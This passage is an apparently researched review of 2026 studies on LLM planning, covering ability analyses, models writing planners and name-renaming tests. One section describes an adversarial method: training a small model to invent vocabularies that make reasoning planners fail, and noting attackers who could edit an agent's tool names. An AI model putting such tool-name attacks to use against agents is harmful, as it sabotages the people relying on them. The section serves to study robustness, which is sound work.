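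Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found signs that judging what is reachable is a separate ability from following the rules. They gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about planning problems, of eight types. Some questions ask which actions are allowed now, or what state results from an action. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every valid plan must make true at some point. The researchers then used a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates hidden abilities from a pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

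*p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, a model that is weak in one ability cannot make up for it with the other.

The first ability mostly concerned single actions and their effects, and it improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second mostly concerned reachability and hardly improved with either. Letting the models keep written lists of visited states and dead ends did not help most of them.

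The split into two abilities is plausible but not firmly established. Adding a second ability to the statistical model raised its accuracy in predicting unseen answers only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The largest language models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the weakness may not extend to Gemini 3.1 Pro or its successors. Still, the split would explain how a model could write long valid plans and be poor at recognising impossible goals. A benchmark with only solvable problems would not detect that weakness.

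### Models that write planners

Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers behind the competition comparison, recommends having a language model write a planner rather than using the model as the planner. In the abstract of an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, Seipp writes that frontier models now beat the strongest planners on several domains but are "still rarely the best choice".

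In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write a program for each of eight domains. The programs took half a second per problem on average and scored 0.91 for plan quality, close to the best planners' 0.93. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.64. Each program cost an average of $1.82 to produce, about the price of 13 GPT-5 answers in the competition study, and can solve new problems in its domain without calling the model again.

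GPT-4o planned badly when asked for a plan directly but could write good programs, which fits the view that a general recipe helps more than search in many benchmark domains. Writing the recipe as code also avoids the long execution that models struggled with in Miconic, because a computer can run a thousand steps without losing its place. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see a broader shift towards generating planners this way, and give reliability and lower running costs as the reasons.

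## How much success still depends on familiar words (2026)

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 competition problems with their original names and still solved 231 when every name was replaced with a random string. By contrast, QwQ-32B had solved anywhere from 5% to 65% of the renamed problems that Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it, depending on the substitute words. In the second half of 2026, one study replaced the names a few at a time, another searched for the most damaging names, and a third examined which questions models get wrong even when the names are ordinary.

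### Renaming by degrees

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld problems. They replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens, using the same substitutes in the rules and the problem. Their sample prompt uses short, neutral labels such as `act1` and `pred7`. The tests of GPT-4 and o1 did not use names like these.

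| Names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27 | 67.5 |
| A quarter | 25 | 62.5 |
| Half | 19 | 47.5 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 37.5 |
| All | 16 | 40.0 |

All five rows use the same 40 problems, with the same legal moves and shortest plans, so harder problems can't explain the drop.

The model could answer that no plan existed, but it never did. Its extra failures came from malformed or illegal actions. The researchers also counted an action as wrong if the model called it by its old name, so a model that understood the problem but wrote "stack" out of habit would fail.

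Debnath and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which a program can find for small problems by trying all plans of one action, then two, and so on. They also looked for an estimate that doesn't require solving the problem. The best was *h*_add, a formula planners use to guide their search. It is calculated as if actions never deleted facts, by finding the earliest step at which each missing goal fact could become true and adding up those step numbers.

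In the three-block example, C is on A and the goal is A on B on C:

| Step | Newly possible actions | Useful new facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | unstack C from A; pick up B | clear(A), holding(B) |
| 2 | pick up A; stack B on C | holding(A), **on(B, C)** |
| 3 | stack A on B | **on(A, B)** |

The goal facts first appear at steps 2 and 3, so *h*_add is 5, one less than the six actions in the shortest plan. The estimate leaves out putting C down, because the hand still counts as empty after it has picked something up. The usual definition also adds up the values of an action's preconditions, but it gives 5 here too. The calculation doesn't use names, so renaming the problem leaves the estimate at 5.

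Across three domains, *h*_add's ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with their ranking by shortest plan length, where 1 is a perfect match. Counting unmet goals gave 0.80. Qwen reached 0.83 when the researchers showed it 20 problems with their plan lengths and asked it to score new ones for difficulty. So it could roughly judge plan length, even for many problems it couldn't solve, though it may have done so largely by counting goals.

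Forty problems are enough to show that renaming hurt this model, but too few to measure the exact curve. If the first and last rows came from separate samples, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The last two rows differ by one problem. In another test, with different problems for each version, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary problems and 35% of the renamed ones. Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model, went from 40% to zero.

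The prompt also affects the result. It told the model to think step by step but to output only the plan, which leaves a standard model nowhere to write its reasoning. The renamed version printed in the appendix still contains a comment identifying it as a "Blocks planning domain", and removing that comment might have lowered the scores further.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss suggests that the strongest models don't depend heavily on familiar words, at least when the replacements are random names. Debnath and colleagues don't claim that these models do, and none of this evidence would support that claim.

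### Words chosen to cause failure

Random names show how much a model loses on average. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, wanted to know how bad the loss could get, so they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to invent harmful names:

1. The small model proposes several vocabularies for a domain.
2. A program inserts each one into a planning problem, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 tries to solve it.
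3. A vocabulary earns a reward if the plan fails, with a bonus for names whose meanings are far from the originals. Duplicate or missing names cost it points.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the successful vocabularies more likely.

During training, another model read the failed attempts and wrote hints about which names had caused trouble. A solver confirmed that the renamed test problems still had solutions.

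The researchers then tried the vocabularies on four other reasoning models, all from 2025. Besides Blocksworld, they used two easy tasks on a small grid: walking to a given object, and fetching a key to unlock a door. Each renamed condition had 250 problems, five for each vocabulary. These are the percentages solved from a single prompt:

| Task and model | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names from the trained model |
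| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlock, DeepSeek R1 | 83 | 73 | 14 |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 16 |
| Unlock, Qwen3-Next-80B | 59 | 47 | 26 |
| Unlock, gpt-oss-120b | 83 | 80 | 55 |
| Go To Object, DeepSeek R1 | 97 | 94 | 29 |
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Go To Object, Qwen3-Next-80B | 92 | 76 | 70 |
| Go To Object, gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 94 | 81 |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek R1 | 89 | 56 | 33 |
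| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 40 |
| Blocksworld, Qwen3-Next-80B | 91 | 28 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 21 | 12 |

The abstract reports drops of over 70%, but only two of these twelve drops are that large in percentage points, and the smallest is 17. An even larger drop, from 98% to 3% on Unlock, occurred when R1 wrote code to find the plan instead of answering directly.

A worst-case result shows that harmful vocabularies exist and that someone can find them, but not how often a user would meet one. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems under 99 out of every 100 vocabularies and 10% under the other one. Its average is about 89%, but its worst case is 10%. The average matters when choosing a model for ordinary work, while the worst case matters if an attacker can edit the names of the tools an agent uses. A planner ignores the meanings of names, so its average and worst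 case are the same.

On the grid tasks, the drop in scores came mostly from the search, since random words usually had little effect. On Blocksworld, random words alone caused most of the drop for all four models, from 33 of the 56 points R1 lost to 48 of the 52 o4-mini lost. This result is an average, and it is more worrying for these models than the headline figure. It also shows how far Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is from what reasoning models achieved a year earlier, although the problems and prompts were different.

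Names could be harmful without simply being opposites of the originals. In one failed Blocksworld problem, two of the blocks were called "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically", and pieces of those names recurred in the names of other blocks, actions and facts. In the original terms, the four blocks stood in a single tower, and R1's plan began by lifting the third block off the top one. R1 wrote in its trace that this was impossible and questioned whether it had identified the objects correctly, but submitted the plan anyway. In an example where it succeeded, the blocks had equally nonsensical names that were easy to tell apart, such as "gonzomango" and "glovesnail".

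Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that part of the drop in performance comes from confusing similar labels. The researchers checked the length of the names, and on the object-finding task the names in R1's failed attempts were shorter on average than those in its successful ones. They didn't check how similar the names were to one another.

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models fail even though they understand the domain. They asked the models to guess the ordinary meaning of each name, then gave them the problem again with those guesses as the names. On the object-finding task, o4-mini's score rose from 60% to 98%. On Blocksworld, o4-mini's score rose from 40% to 64% and R1's from 33% to 55%.

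This improves on the 2024 test, in which GPT-4 received a dictionary of the codewords and had to translate and plan in one answer. Splitting the job into separate prompts recovered much of the loss without a dictionary. For Blocksworld, however, "understand" is too strong a word, because the model that judged the translations accepted only about half of them and had already rated about a third of the disguised names as similar to the originals. The new names were probably also easier to tell apart, so the gain doesn't prove that the models needed meaningful words.

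Retrying after a failed plan helped R1 more than translation did. With up to three attempts and a verifier that flagged failed plans, R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with harmful names, while o4-mini solved 44%. In 2023, GPT-4 repaired only 5 of 50 failed Mystery Blocksworld plans in up to 15 rounds.

### People also struggle with unfamiliar versions

Katz and colleagues had objected that strange names may impair a model for reasons unrelated to planning. People show a similar weakness. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists John Hayes, Herbert Simon and Kenneth Kotovsky studied puzzles that share the structure of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi but have different cover stories. In one, monsters pass globes to each other, and in another they change the sizes of the globes they are holding.

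People solved the ordinary disk puzzle in under two minutes on average but needed about half an hour for the version with changing globes. Across a wider set of stories, the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest. This slowdown doesn't show that people solved the disk puzzle by pattern matching alone, so a large drop in performance after renaming isn't enough to show that a model can't reason. That weakens the inference Valmeekam and colleagues drew from GPT-4's steep drop.

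The comparison has limits. The monster stories differ in more than names, since changing a globe's size is harder to picture than moving a disk. The psychologists also measured time, whereas researchers testing language models count correct answers. None of the renaming studies described here, from 2023 to 2026, tested people on the renamed problems.

In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the puzzle directly solved the changing-globes version in half the time taken by those with paper and pencil, so part of the difficulty lay in keeping track of an unfamiliar situation. QwQ wrote more than four times as much on renamed problems as on ordinary ones and still failed most of them, though a reasoning trace might be expected to help a model keep track too. The human results make some loss of accuracy on renamed problems understandable, but not one that persists after thousands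 of words of reasoning.

### What models get wrong with ordinary names

Some failures have nothing to do with vocabulary. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into eight kinds of question about problems in 13 domains, described in ordinary English. One question describes packages, trucks and airplanes, and asks what changes when someone loads package p3 into truck t1. The answer is that p3 becomes "in t1" and stops being "at" its old location. Models write their own answers, and a program checks them.

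OpenAI's o1-preview answered 89% of these questions about single actions correctly, and 80% of those that asked for a good next action. It scored 66% or less on the other six kinds. Huang and colleagues, whose July 2026 analysis found two separate abilities behind such scores, call them operational reasoning and structural enumeration:

| The model must give | Ability most in demand |
| --- | --- |
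| Every action allowed now | Operational reasoning |
| The facts that an action changes | Operational reasoning |
| The first illegal action in a plan | Operational reasoning |
| An action that brings the goal closer | Operational reasoning, but only weakly |
| A fact that can never become true | Structural enumeration |
| An action that can never become allowed | Structural enumeration |
| A fact that every valid plan must make true | Structural enumeration |
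| A plan with its needless actions removed | Neither strongly |

Their method, item response theory, estimates the ability scores and question difficulties that best explain which questions each model got right. If all the questions drew on one ability, a model that did better on one kind of question should also do better on the others. A single ability score fits the results badly when larger models do much better at listing allowed actions but no better at equally difficult questions about finding unreachable facts.

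The researchers compared versions with one to four abilities. The version with two abilities, where success required both, gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. Adding a second ability hardly helped when strength in one could make up for weakness in the other.

They then estimated how model size and working methods related to each ability. The figures are on the scale of the ability scores, where higher is better:

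| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning before answering | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning with scratch files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

The last two rows are relative to answering directly, and the scratch files hold the model's lists of visited states and dead ends.

Huang and colleagues tried other kinds of help on Qwen3.5-27B. It could write a program to list the reachable states, receive a correct list from the researchers, or use a memory method based on reflecting on its attempts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

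| Question | Reasoning alone | Own program | Correct list supplied | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreachable fact | 56.9 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| Fact every plan needs | 53.8 | 22.3 | 52.3 | 65.4 |
| Action never allowed | 6.9 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| All allowed actions | 39.2 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| Effects of an action | 76.2 | 13.1 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| First illegal action | 93.1 | 55.4 | 94.6 | 96.2 |

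The programs failed mainly because the model misstated the problem in code. Whenever a program listed the states correctly, the final answer was right. The researchers conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one reliably. This conclusion fits the results for questions about unreachable facts, where a misleading list also lowered accuracy by 23 points. It fits the other two structural questions much less well, because a correct list barely changed those scores, and the memory method helped more with facts that every plan needs.

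The researchers also point out that models did far better on yes-or-no questions, with the largest gain on those that demanded structural enumeration. Guessing explains much of this, because it gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and so raises the lowest written scores the most. The multiple-choice results are more persuasive. On actions that can never become allowed, average accuracy rose from 3% to about 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Recognising a correct answer was evidently much easier than finding one.

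Nobody has tested these questions with unfamiliar names, so we don't know which ability such names impair. The illegal actions in Debnath and colleagues' test suggest that it is operational reasoning. If so, larger models and longer reasoning should keep reducing the drop in performance that unfamiliar names cause, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's result suggests they already have. They would help less with problems that require working out what can never happen.
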